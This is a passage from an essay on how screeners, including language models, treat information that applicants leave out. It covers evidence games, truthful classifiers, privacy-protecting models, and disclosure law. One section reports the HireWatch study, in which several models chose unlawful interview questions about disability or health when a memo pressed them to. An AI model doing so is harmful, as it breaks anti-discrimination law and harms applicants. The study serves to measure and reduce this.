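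A score between the two is harder to interpret. The model might have weighed up why an applicant would leave the cause out, or the word "illness" might simply lower scores and the words "no health problem" raise them. Further comparisons can separate these explanations, because a reader who draws inferences from silence should respond to circumstances that leave the applicant's own text unchanged:

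- The silence penalty should grow when the form asks about the fact directly, since people with nothing to report can then say so.
- It should also grow when the screener's instructions say that the fact is common among applicants, and shrink when they say that it is rare.
- It should shrink when applicants have an innocent reason to say little, such as a strict word limit or a question that many people find intrusive.

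Researchers should also repeat the comparison with names that suggest different groups. If silence hurts Black applicants more than white ones, the model is inferring the missing information from race, as Agan and Starr believe employers did.

Large models have some of the ability that these inferences require. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments with evidence from historical criminal trials, such models revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory recommends. However, the models eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiments did not test how they treat missing evidence.

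Even a model that can draw the inference may not produce unravelling. In the five-applicant example, the value of silence falls from 60 to 20 because the employer keeps track of who is still silent. A deployed model usually judges each application separately, without information about who else disclosed. If it values silence at 60 and nobody retrains or instructs it to do otherwise, the process stops after the first round. The applicants worth 80 and 100 disclose, and those worth 20 and 40 are still valued at 60. The institution could avoid this by deciding in advance how its screener will score a blank and telling applicants.

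## The view that rules can make candour the best choice

An institution that decides in advance how to score missing information can choose a rule under which no applicant gains by leaving out a true fact. A screener that follows such a rule is a truthful screener. On this view, strategic omission is a fault in the decision rule, which its author can correct. The main support comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for self-interested people. Its proofs cover rules that work from a fixed list of facts, so applying them to a language model requires further argument.

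### The revelation principle

In the invented example, the woman with the 14-month gap scores 71 if she gives only her dates and 64 if she mentions her illness, so she gives only her dates. The institution could change the rule to give her 71 either way. Her score would stay the same, and she would no longer have a reason to hide the illness.

The same repair works for other rules. The institution works out which report would serve each person best under the old rule, and the new rule gives them the result of that report if they tell the whole truth. According to the revelation principle, when people can report anything, an institution can replace any rule that people game with one that achieves the same results and makes the truth their best report. This narrows the search for the best rule to rules of the second kind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version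 of the principle to Gibbard in 1973.

Changing the rule does not get the institution a better result. An employer that wanted to count the illness against the woman failed under the old rule because she hid it, and it stops trying under the new one.

### When applicants can make only some reports

All job applicants want the job, so if they could claim anything, they would all make whatever claim wins it, and no rule could tell them apart. Screening works because applicants can make some false or incomplete reports but not others, which economists call partial verification. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of a person with heavy debts and no job, who cannot pass for a wealthy person with a secure career. Partial verification also describes honest applicants, who can omit facts but cannot invent them.

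The revelation principle can fail in such settings. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out the condition under which it still holds: the possible reports must be transitive, so that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

Exaggeration often breaks this condition. Suppose that junior, mid-level and senior programmers can each overstate their grade by one step without getting caught, and an employer wants everyone except the juniors. If it accepts only people who say they are senior, the mid-level programmers will exaggerate and get in, while the juniors can claim only to be mid-level and will be rejected. A rule that led everyone to tell the truth would have to accept people who say they are mid-level, but then the juniors would say so too. The employer therefore does better with a rule that relies on some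 people exaggerating.

Omitting facts is transitive, because an applicant who can omit one fact and then another can omit both at once. So when applicants can omit facts but not lie, an institution loses nothing by considering only rules that make full disclosure an applicant's best choice.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection and every applicant wants to be accepted. This means no known method can find the best rule in every large case in a practical amount of time. When the principle holds and all applicants rank the outcomes in the same order, Zhang and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best truthful rule.

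### Truthful classifiers

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, designed rules for applicants who can drop facts but not alter them. Their classifier f gives each application a 1 for acceptance or a 0 for rejection. It is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

for every application x and every x′ that an applicant can produce by dropping facts from x.

The definition does not determine how well candid applicants do. A rule that scores both of the woman's honest options at 64 is as truthful as one that scores both at 71, but only the second puts her above the cutoff of 68.

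An institution could reject all incomplete applications if every applicant had every document, but some applicants really lack one. For example, some applicants to US colleges take one admissions test, the SAT or the ACT, and others take both. Krishnaswamy and colleagues imagine a college that sees only these scores, each either high or low. Ideally, it would accept people who took only the ACT and scored high, and reject people with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But people with both scores can withhold the low SAT score, so the college cannot accept the first group without also accepting the second.

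An example with invented numbers shows how it should choose. Suppose 30 applicants took only the ACT and scored high, and 18 of them would do well at the college. Another 40 scored low on the SAT and high on the ACT, and 8 of them would do well.

| Decision on (missing, high) | Decision on (low, high) | Wrong decisions if nobody hides a score | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | 12 + 8 = 20 | No |
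| Reject | Reject | 18 + 8 = 26 | Yes |
| Accept | Accept | 12 + 32 = 44 | Yes |
| Reject | Accept | 18 + 32 = 50 | Yes |

The college cannot achieve the result in the first row, because the 40 applicants would drop their SAT scores and it would make 44 wrong decisions. The college's best truthful choice is to reject both groups, which is also the solution in Krishnaswamy and colleagues' example.

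For longer lists of facts, the method turns the problem into a network. Each possible application is a point with links to two terminals, acceptance and rejection, and the method must cut one of the two links. Cutting the link to rejection accepts the application and adds one error for each unsuitable person who has it. Cutting the link to acceptance rejects the application and adds one error for each suitable person who has it. An unbreakable one-way link from (low, high) to (missing, high) rules out rejecting the first while accepting the second. The minimum cut is the set of cuts that separates the terminals with the smallest error total, and it gives the truthful classifier with the fewest errors. For the two groups above, that total is 26.

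To use this method, an employer must know how common each possible application is. With 30 yes-or-no facts, any of which may be missing, there are 3³⁰ (about 206 trillion) possible applications, and no employer has seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also prove that every truthful classifier consists of one or more routes to acceptance, each of which requires a fixed set of facts and ignores everything else. An applicant needs to succeed on only one route, so disclosing another fact can help but never hurt. In the two-test example, the best classifier has a single route, a high SAT score. A warehouse could have one route for people with a clean record check and another for people with ten years of good references. The man with the burglary conviction could use the second and lose nothing by mentioning the conviction.

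A third method adapts logistic regression, a standard formula that accepts an applicant if

β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ ≥ 0,

where each x is a fact expressed as a number and each β is its weight. A missing fact counts as 0. If no fact has a negative value and no weight is negative, dropping a fact cannot raise the total, so the training procedure resets any negative weight to zero. To make use of a bad fact, the designer turns it round. If the number of missed payments runs from 0 to 5, the formula can use five minus that number. A person with two missed payments then gets a value of 3, while a person who leaves the answer blank gets 0, the same as someone who missed five.

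### The price in accuracy and who pays it

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested their methods on credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted values at random to represent facts that applicants lack. Simulated applicants then withheld further facts whenever that turned a rejection into an acceptance.

The table shows the results with a fifth of the values deleted and with numbers sorted into bands. Ordinary logistic regression used an average or typical value in place of each blank.

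| Country | Ordinary, nobody hides facts | Ordinary, applicants hide facts | Truthful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants hide nothing, the truthful version loses between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points of accuracy. When applicants hide facts, ordinary regression does no better than guessing in Poland and Taiwan. But in a test with only four facts per person and no bands, its accuracy in Australia fell just from 79.6% to 79.1%, because the values it filled in happened to count against applicants.

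These results assume that applicants know the rule exactly, which makes ordinary regression look more vulnerable than it would be if they had to guess. They also assume that the institution learned its rule from complete and honest records. An employer whose past applicants hid their illnesses does not have such records, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

The accuracy figures also don't show who is harmed by the errors. In the invented college example, 18 people who would have done well lose their places because they took only one test and the college cannot tell them apart from people who hid a low score. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare them to immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider some of this harm inevitable, because if a person could get in without supplying any facts, everyone could get in by withholding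 them all. When one group has more missing records than another, it bears most of the harm.

### Committing to a rule in advance

A truthful rule protects candid applicants only if the institution keeps to it. Once the woman has mentioned her illness, an employer may be tempted to count it against her despite the rule. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) compares an institution that commits to a rule with one that reads each application and then chooses a reward that seems to fit. It proves that, under certain conditions, the institution gains nothing by committing.

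In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. Without commitment, professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows nothing

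(0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

The dean cannot pay professors with bad news less than those with no news, because professors will reveal bad news only if it pays at least as well as silence. Even if he commits to a pay rule, the best he can do is pay 50 for both, the same as before. If his loss is the square of the gap between salary and value, paying 50 for silence gives an average loss of 150. Paying 60, as a naive reader would, raises the loss to 225. Paying 30, which treats silence as the worst case, raises it to 450 because it underpays all the professors who have no news.

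The proof depends on four conditions:

- The professor can show all or part of his evidence but cannot fake any, and the possible reports are transitive.
- Every professor wants the highest possible salary.
- The salary can take any value, and for any mix of professors the dean has one best salary and does steadily worse as he moves away from it.
- A professor who would earn the same either way shows everything, and the dean takes unexpected evidence at face value.

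Without the last condition, there could be a stable outcome in which nobody shows any evidence because the dean would ignore it.

The theorem compares committing to a rule in advance with relying on a reader who draws the right inference from silence. A model screener may draw the wrong one. If it values silence at 60 in the dean's situation, an institution would make better decisions by fixing the value at 50 in advance. The theorem is therefore no reason for an employer to let the model decide how to treat blanks.

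Hart and colleagues also conclude that courts should be allowed to count a defendant's silence against him, because the best rule uses the same inferences as a sceptical reader. Their model measures only how well the reward fits the person, so it leaves out any other reason to protect silence.

Many institutions promise not to punish applicants for leaving information out. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023) analyses colleges that make this promise about test scores, and compares three ways of filling in a missing score. A college could use the average score of otherwise similar applicants, so that those who scored below it gain by withholding. It could use the average of the scores that similar applicants submitted. The lowest scorer among them would then do better to withhold, and the process repeats until nobody submits. Or it could use the average of those who withheld. The highest scorer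 among them would then do better to submit, and this repeats until everyone submits. Only the third rule makes candour the best choice, and it makes the test compulsory in practice.

Most screening ends in acceptance or rejection, which breaks the condition that the reward can take any value. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) illustrates the problem using the example of a manufacturer that wants the US aviation regulator to approve an aircraft design. Half of all designs are good. The maker of a bad design has evidence of its faults two-thirds of the time and can withhold it. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so it approves only if the design has at least a two-thirds chance of being good.

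If makers reveal every fault they know of, three-quarters of the designs with no reported fault are good, and the regulator approves them. Makers who know of faults then gain by hiding them. If they all do so, only half of the designs with no reported fault are good, and the regulator rejects everything. Makers now gain nothing by hiding faults, so those with a slight preference for honesty reveal them again, which makes hiding worthwhile again. No stable outcome satisfies Hart and colleagues' fourth condition.

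Jiang restores stability by assuming that makers are slightly unsure how strict the regulator is. Hiding then always has some chance of success, so all makers hide, and the regulator rejects almost every design, including the good ones. This version is closer to hiring, where applicants rarely know the cutoff.

Committing to a rule would not help the regulator in this example. If it approved silent designs, it would let in all the hidden faults and lose 0.5 per design on average. If it could find out every fault that makers know of, it would gain 1/2 × 1 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 per design, but no rule for scoring silence can reveal those faults, so it needs another way to learn of them.

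### What carries over to a language model

None of these proofs shows that a language model scoring free text is truthful. An institution could give a model this property by following the logic of the revelation principle, scoring every shortened version of an application and keeping the highest score. Applicants could then gain nothing by deleting a sentence, provided the model always gives the same text the same score. But scoring every shortened version is impractical, and testing only the versions with one sentence missing would not be enough. An applicant could delete one sentence herself, let the screener delete another, and get a higher score than either deletion gives alone. The method also ignores every fact that would lower the score, including a burglary that the employer has good reason to consider.

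Alternatively, the model could fill in a fixed form, and the decision could be made by a formula under which candour is the applicant's best choice. That guarantee would then depend on how the model fills in the form. If the word "illness" leads it to enter a lower rating for communication, the applicant again does better by omitting the illness.

An institution can also test a screener by submitting pairs of applications that differ by one fact. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) uses three profiles with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One discloses a past or present disability, one denies any, and one declines to answer. A screener makes candour the best choice only if disclosing never scores lower than declining. An average difference of zero across many applicants is not enough, because gains for some can cancel losses for others.

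Such tests need many applications. Suppose repeated scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 11.3 points, and reducing the standard error of the average difference to 1 point takes roughly 128 pairs. Even a large test can find violations but cannot rule them out among the millions of versions nobody tried.

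A test for omission must be accompanied by a test of accuracy, since a screener that gives everyone the same score never rewards omission. Chen and Xiao found in their experiments with reworded résumés that accuracy and stability are separate properties, and this is likely true here too.

### Reducing the reward for presentation

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) consider applicants who use AI to improve their writing. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, they propose that the employer run every résumé through its own language model, score both the submitted and the rewritten version, and use the higher score. The idea relies on their finding that a second rewrite changes a résumé much less than the first, so applicants who had no good model of their own gain most. They prove that the method never widens the gap between two groups with unequal tools, provided one group's tool is at least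 as good as the other's and the employer's best cutoff stays the same.

They tested the scheme on 520 résumés from project managers and designers, using a scorer that compares words and is not a language model. Half the applicants could use GPT-4o and the other half had no AI. Among qualified applicants, the gap in acceptance rates between the two groups fell from 10 percentage points to 5 for the project manager job, and from 27 to 1 for the design job.

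Both the proof and the experiment assume that rewriting does not change the facts. The employer's model cannot restore a fact that an applicant left out, and it keeps the mention of illness in the résumé of someone who disclosed it. The scheme therefore evens out style but does not remove the disclosure penalty.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) recommend relying less on what applicants write. In their model, an employer can see credentials and work history but has to judge other qualities from reports that applicants can inflate with some effort. They prove that as people differ more in how easily they can inflate reports, the best rule comes close to ignoring the reports. A rule with two tracks captures most of the value that remains. People with strong credentials get in without submitting a report, and some others can qualify with a strong one. The proof assumes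 that, among people with equal credentials, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to ability. Because the model's employer can see work history, the result does not cover a candidate who leaves a job off her CV.

### Asking for what is missing

A model interviewer can ask about facts that an application leaves out. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes one built from two copies of GPT-5, one that asks questions and one that keeps a running estimate of the applicant's level on each criterion. In one case, an applicant had claimed on a résumé that a fraud-detection model went into use, then explained that a reorganization had prevented this. The system withdrew the credit but did not count the correction as a sign of low ability. A screener that responds this way penalizes candour less than one that marks the applicant down for the failed project.

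The test used 180 simulated applicants, each based on a real résumé and one of six ability profiles. They were instructed to answer the interviewer's questions and volunteer nothing else. From the résumé alone, the system identified the right profile 16.7% of the time, no better than chance. After 12 questions and answers, it was right 76.1% of the time. But the applicants were simulated, and the profiles described skills, which most applicants are glad to discuss. The result may not hold for real people deciding whether to reveal an illness or a conviction.

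Field experiments suggest that interviews of this kind can improve hiring. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka and Palikot (2025) found that candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, though both estimates are imprecise. Zhao and Wei describe a much larger experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, which randomly assigned 53,660 applications to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters still made the decisions, and the AI interviews led to more job offers and more people starting work.

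Neither result shows that applicants revealed facts that count against them. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares AI and human interviewers who follow the same instructions in the same chat window. Participants knew which kind of interviewer they had, which may have changed how much they disclosed.

Interviews also take up applicants' time. In Aka and Palikot's study, 75% of the people invited never completed the interview, which fitted low motivation better than low ability. Once the interviewer asks the woman about her gap, staying silent means visibly refusing to answer. Candour becomes her best choice only if the screener scores her answer no lower than a refusal.

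### Declining to decide

When the evidence is thin, a screener can defer, passing the case on without accepting or rejecting the applicant. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tests a rule for interview answers with three criteria per question. The system advances an applicant if it can quote positive evidence from her answer on all three criteria. It rejects her if it can quote evidence of poor practice on any of them, and otherwise it defers. It also defers if three differently worded versions of the same answer do not all lead to the same decision.

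On 216 synthetic answers, the full system decided 85.2% of cases and disagreed with the reference judgments in 3.8% of those. A simpler version that only sorted the evidence decided 92.6% and disagreed in 4.5%. The simpler version made six unsupported decisions to advance an applicant, all on answers written to omit necessary information. The reference judgments came largely from AI, so these figures measure consistency between models more than accuracy.

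The rule treats missing evidence differently from bad evidence, which gives applicants a reason to leave things out. Suppose the system counts the nurse's account of her dosing error as evidence of poor practice. If her other evidence is good, the system rejects her when she mentions the error and at worst defers her when she leaves it out. A truthful rule has to treat her at least as well when she mentions it as when she doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' method can find the best such rule for three outcomes, provided every applicant prefers acceptance to deferral and deferral to rejection. That rule would have to stop either rejecting some people who report poor practice or deferring some people who say too little.

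An institution could avoid that choice by using the deferral to ask for the missing fact. If a follow-up interviewer asks the nurse about past errors and she answers honestly, her earlier silence only delays the decision. If nobody asks, the deferral gives her a second chance that a more candid nurse does not get.

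## The view that some omissions should be protected

A truthful screener removes the reward for leaving a fact out, but whether the institution should have that fact is a separate question. Suppose the illness behind the woman's 14-month gap is over and has no bearing on the job. If explaining the gap lowers her score by seven points, the penalty is the employer's mistake, and staying silent protects her from it. On this view, institutions should sometimes protect silence instead of trying to draw the fact out. The view depends on a moral difference between withholding a fact and lying about it, and on some way to tell which facts an applicant may withhold.

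### Withholding and lying

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as making a statement one does not believe, with the intention that someone else believe it. A person who makes no statement therefore does not lie, unless the silence stands for an answer. In a 1987 Californian case, a prospective juror kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, if a form instructs applicants to leave a box blank when they have no convictions, a blank can be a lie.

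An applicant can still deceive by staying silent. The encyclopedia distinguishes being ignorant, which is not knowing something, from being mistaken, which is believing something false. An employer who has no idea why the woman was out of work is only ignorant. If he wrongly assumes she was travelling, and she notices but doesn't correct him, the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan would say that she deceives him by omission. Narrower definitions of deception require her to have caused the false belief.

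Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, but he thought that people may keep things to themselves. "Every human being has his secrets and dare not confide blindly in others," he wrote, as quoted in Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* (2018). He reasoned that other people may exploit or repeat what they learn. Kant made the same distinction in a letter to Maria von Herbert, who had lost the affection of the man she loved after telling him something she had long kept from him. *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006) defends the distinction against the philosopher Rae Langton and argues that letting someone remain ignorant is not necessarily deceptive and may be permissible.

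Thomas Nagel's essay "Concealment and Exposure" (1998) argues that reticence need not be dishonest. Its conventions are generally known, so nobody expects to hear everything and nobody is misled. *Concealment And Exposure*, D'Arcy's 2005 review of the book that reprints the essay, reports Nagel's view that if people ignored these conventions, private material would enter public life and cause constant conflict, and public opinion would come to police people's inner lives.

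Nagel's argument applies well to a CV, since every recruiter knows that candidates choose what to put in one. But Mahon's distinction between reticence and keeping a secret makes the argument narrower than it seems. A passenger who doesn't tell the stranger in the next seat about her tumour or her salary is merely reticent, because neither matters to the conversation. If she keeps her salary from her husband, that may be a secret. Mahon argues that secrets need a justification, though a weaker one than lies need, whereas many philosophers think that secrets, unlike lies, need none unless something else makes them wrong. If Mahon is right, an applicant who withholds something relevant to the job needs a reason.

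### The case for candour

*Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant* (2011) sets out the objection that privacy is a cloak for deception and vice, that the virtuous have nothing to hide, and that everyone therefore owes full disclosure. The example of the deaf programmer answers this objection, because she has done nothing wrong and still has good reason to fear how disclosure would affect her score. Better objections concern the people affected by an applicant's silence.

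An application exists so that the employer can judge whom to hire, and the employer will pay the wages and answer for the new hire's mistakes. An applicant who accepts the benefits of that exchange while withholding information the employer needs is treating the employer unfairly, even if every word she writes is true.

People outside the exchange may have a stronger claim. If the man with the burglary conviction is to hold keys to other people's homes, the householders bear a risk they have not agreed to and cannot question him. Mahon thinks it may be wrong not to tell a stranger on a plane that their mole looks suspicious. Silence is harder to defend when the person keeping silent is the possible source of harm.

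Competing applicants also lose, both those who disclose the same history and those who have nothing to disclose but whose silence also raises suspicion.

These claims differ in scope. Having an interest in a fact does not give an employer a right to know it. A planned pregnancy may cost an employer money, but most people would still say it is none of the employer's business. The competitors' complaint also depends on whether the fact should count. If illness should not count, the candid rival was wronged mainly by the employer that marked her down. If the burglary should count, the man who concealed it wronged her too. Third parties have a claim even when the employer's motives are poor, but it covers few facts, because most illnesses, pregnancies and disabilities endanger nobody.

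Applicants and employers are both poor judges of which omissions should be protected, because each has a stake in the answer. Public rules can settle the question for both in advance.

### Where the law draws the line

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking applicants, before a job offer, whether they have a disability or how severe it is. Employers may ask whether an applicant can perform the tasks of the job. After making an offer, they may require a medical examination if they require one of everyone entering that kind of job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, has published examples of forbidden questions. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) lists many of them, including "Do you have any disabilities?" and "How many days were you sick last year?" Asking the woman whether illness caused her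 gap would come close to the second question.

The deaf programmer's need for captions calls for a more precise rule. The EEOC allows employers to ask whether applicants need adjustments for the hiring process itself, but lists "Do you need reasonable accommodation to perform this job?" as an unlawful question. Healthy applicants may also legally volunteer that they are healthy, much as some workers volunteer their pay under salary-history bans.

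Under the UK's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a conviction becomes "spent" after a period without reoffending, and an applicant may then treat a question about his past as if it did not cover that conviction. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of more than one and up to four years becomes spent four years after it ends. If the man's sentence for burglary fell within this range, he can answer "none" ten years later, and the employer is not allowed to reject him for the conviction or for keeping quiet about it. Applicants don't have to weigh the risk to third parties themselves, because Parliament has done so job by job and made exceptions for sensitive work. These exceptions include many jobs in health care and with children, where employers may ask about some spent convictions.

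German law goes further and protects some false answers. Section 123 of the Civil Code lets an employer cancel a contract induced by deliberate deceit, but the Federal Labour Court applies this only if the employer was entitled to ask the question. In 2003 the court held that an employer filling a permanent post may generally not ask about pregnancy, even if the pregnancy will at first prevent the woman from doing the work. A pregnant applicant who answers "no" therefore keeps her job. A right to decline would help her much less, because refusing to answer would suggest that she is pregnant. Her answer goes beyond honest omission, but the court's rule shows that protecting a secret can require protecting a false answer once someone has asked about it.

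Insurance law starts from the opposite presumption. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), the English judge Lord Mansfield reasoned that the customer knows most of the facts that determine the risk and that the insurer has to rely on him. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business buying insurance must still volunteer the material facts it knows or ought to know. Since an Act of 2012, consumers have only had to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything, and they need not volunteer facts the insurer didn't ask about. If a consumer's misrepresentation is deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse every claim.

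The duty to disclose is stricter in insurance because an illness changes the expected cost of the contract, and other customers share that cost through their premiums. But lawmakers can also limit which facts insurers may use. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) point out in *I Prefer Not To Say* that US rules let health insurers vary premiums by only five factors: location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and whether it covers dependants. The duty is even stricter in benefit claims, where leaving out a partner may count as fraud.

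The European Union's AI Act regulates screening systems more than the questions applicants are asked. It classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system. None of these duties specifies how a system must score a missing answer. The Act originally applied the duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.

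### Whether models ask unlawful questions

A ban on questions protects applicants only if the interviewer obeys it, and employers can now have a language model prepare the interview. *HireWatch* tests whether a model doing this picks unlawful questions. Nghiem and colleagues assembled 200 interview questions, 50 of them unlawful under US federal law and 150 lawful. Nine licensed attorneys checked the labels. For 48 of the 50 unlawful questions, at least two of the three attorneys who reviewed the question agreed that it was unlawful. The model receives a job description and must choose 25 questions from the bank. If it chose at random, 25% of its choices would be unlawful on average.

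The researchers then varied how much pressure the prompts put on the models. The mildest prompts contain only the job title, duties and working conditions. The others add one of four memos, in which a hiring manager wants to know about the candidate's home life and health, a senior executive sets the hiring guidelines aside, a company policy makes certain personal topics mandatory, or an insurer demands staff without pre-existing conditions. The main experiment covered 18 models, 20 jobs and four levels of instruction about the law in 50,400 trials.

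When given only job details, no model chose more than 6.6% unlawful questions on average. The memos raised the rate substantially, and the policy and insurance memos raised it most. The table shows some of the results for prompts with no instruction to obey the law.

| Who chose the questions | Job duties only | With the policy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human HR professionals | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 63.4% |

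Nine of the 18 models did worse than the human professionals under the policy memo. Newer models were often much better. Under the insurance memo, the rate was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero throughout. Even these models now have successors, so the high figures are a poor guide to the best current systems, but they matter for employers who run older or cheaper ones. The researchers switched off Gemini 2.5 Pro's extended reasoning for the main experiment, which may have affected its result.

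An instruction that named the relevant laws removed most of the problem. Averaged over the four memos, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 36.9% to 1.2%, and under the policy memo it cut the human rate to 1.9%. Adding the full legal text helped most models little, which suggests that they already had the legal knowledge and needed a prompt to apply it. The models chose questions about disability and genetic information about three times as often as questions about race or colour. Several of the most popular unlawful questions sounded practical, such as one about reasonable accommodation and one about childcare.

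*HireWatch* measures which questions a model selects, but not how the model scores an applicant who declines to answer. A screener could follow every rule about questions and still lower her score for declining.

### Ignoring the choice not to share

Leemann and colleagues address that second problem for models that predict an outcome from a table of facts. Their example is a health insurer that offers customers an optional fitness app. People who use such apps tend to exercise more, so the insurer could infer from a customer's refusal that she is less fit and charge her more.

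The researchers call their remedy Protected User Consent. Write b for the facts that everyone must provide, z for the optional fact, and a for the choice, which is 1 if the person shares z and 0 if she doesn't. If Y is the outcome the model predicts and E stands for its average, then for the usual squared-error measure of accuracy the protected model is

f = E[Y | b] if a = 0, and

f = E[Y | b, a = 1, z] if a = 1.

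Someone who shares information gets a prediction based on it, while someone who withholds it gets the average for everyone with the same basic facts, whether or not they shared. The definition also has an unusual requirement that the model be no more accurate for people who withhold than the best model that uses only the basic facts. Any extra accuracy would have to come from treating their silence as evidence.

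To train such a model, Leemann and colleagues copy every training record that includes the optional fact and delete the fact from the copy. Their example has three customers from the same state with the same basic plan.

| Record | Fitness score | Treatment costs |
|---|---|---|
| First customer | 87% | $3,000 |
| Copy | Blank | $3,000 |
| Second customer | 92% | $5,000 |
| Copy | Blank | $5,000 |
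| Third customer | Blank | $64,000 |

Without the copies, only the customer with the highest costs has a blank score, so a model would learn to predict $64,000 for anyone who withholds a score. Adding the copies brings the average for a blank to (3,000 + 5,000 + 64,000) / 3 = $24,000, the same as the average for all three customers. With several optional facts, the number of copies multiplies, so the method instead draws fuller records more often and deletes each optional fact with a probability of one half.

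The researchers tested this on eight real data sets. In most of them, they simulated who withheld a fact and made the odds of withholding it depend on its value. An ordinary model gave non-sharers worse predictions than their basic facts justified. In a diabetes data set, 60.3% of non-sharers received the favourable prediction from a model that used only basic facts, 45.2% from the ordinary model and 61.2% from the protected one.

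Protection costs some accuracy. The next table gives error rates when simulated people share a fact only if it helps them.

| Data set and optional fact | Basic facts only | Protected model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, glucose level | 29.3% | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Reoffending, number of prior offences | 42.9% | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Income, level of education | 16.1% | 15.9% | 14.9% |

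The protected model's error rate is 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's, but lower than that of a model that never collects the optional fact. An institution can therefore benefit from the information some people choose to share without penalizing those who don't.

The method would stop the unravelling in the case of the woman with the gap. If 71 is the average score for everyone with such a gap, a protected model keeps giving 71 to applicants who don't explain theirs, however many healthy applicants disclose that they are healthy. She could therefore stay silent and still score above the cutoff of 68.

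A language model that scores free text has no separate field for the optional fact, and there is usually no record of how past applicants turned out, so an employer cannot directly copy the training procedure. The definition still suggests testing that an application marked "prefer not to say" gets the same score as an otherwise identical application on a form without that question.

### Showing people what disclosure does

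Another approach lets people choose whether to report personal characteristics. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, call models of this kind participatory systems. Such a system offers a general prediction that uses no personal characteristics and shows how much more accurate the prediction should become if the person reports, say, her age or HIV status. It is designed so that reporting a characteristic improves expected accuracy, and someone who reports nothing gets predictions at least as accurate as those of a general model.

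These promises are needed because using personal data can make predictions worse for some people. In the researchers' illustration, a general model makes 50 errors among 101 people. A model that also uses age and sex makes only 24, but all of them are for older women, for whom the general model makes none. If each group can choose its model, the errors drop to zero.

Joren and colleagues built such systems for six clinical prediction tasks and compared them with models that require everyone to report. Versions that let people report some characteristics and withhold others were the most accurate overall on all six. For sleep apnoea, the error rate fell from 29.1% to about 24%. Letting people opt out brought the rate only to 28.9%, and the rest of the fall came from fitting separate models to different groups. The systems also requested less information. One that predicted deaths in intensive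 care showed HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over that giving their age would cut the error rate by 21.5 points. It did not request the age of younger HIV-positive patients, because the answer would not have helped.

All of this assumes that people want an accurate prediction. Patients usually do, though Joren and colleagues exclude cases such as predicting organ failure for a transplant, where some patients would prefer an inaccurate one. Job applicants are nearly always like those patients, because they want a high score whether or not it is accurate. If a screener showed the woman her two scores, she would learn that she should leave the illness out. Showing her the scores might still be fairer than letting only well-advised applicants find this out, but it would not make anyone more candid.

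### What an institution gives up by protecting silence

Protecting silence conflicts with learning every relevant fact, because the inference that hurts the silent applicant also pushes others to disclose. With a sceptical reader, each of the five applicants worth between 20 and 100 points ends up with a score that matches her worth. But if they look identical on their basic facts, a model with Protected User Consent gives any silent applicant a score of 60, so those worth 80 and 100 disclose and those worth 20 and 40 stay silent.

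| Rule | Score for silence | Score for the applicant worth 20 if she discloses | Average overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reading | 20 | 20 | 0 points |
| Protected User Consent | 60 | 20 | 12 points |
| The same, with disclosure only ever raising a score | 60 | 60 | 12 points |

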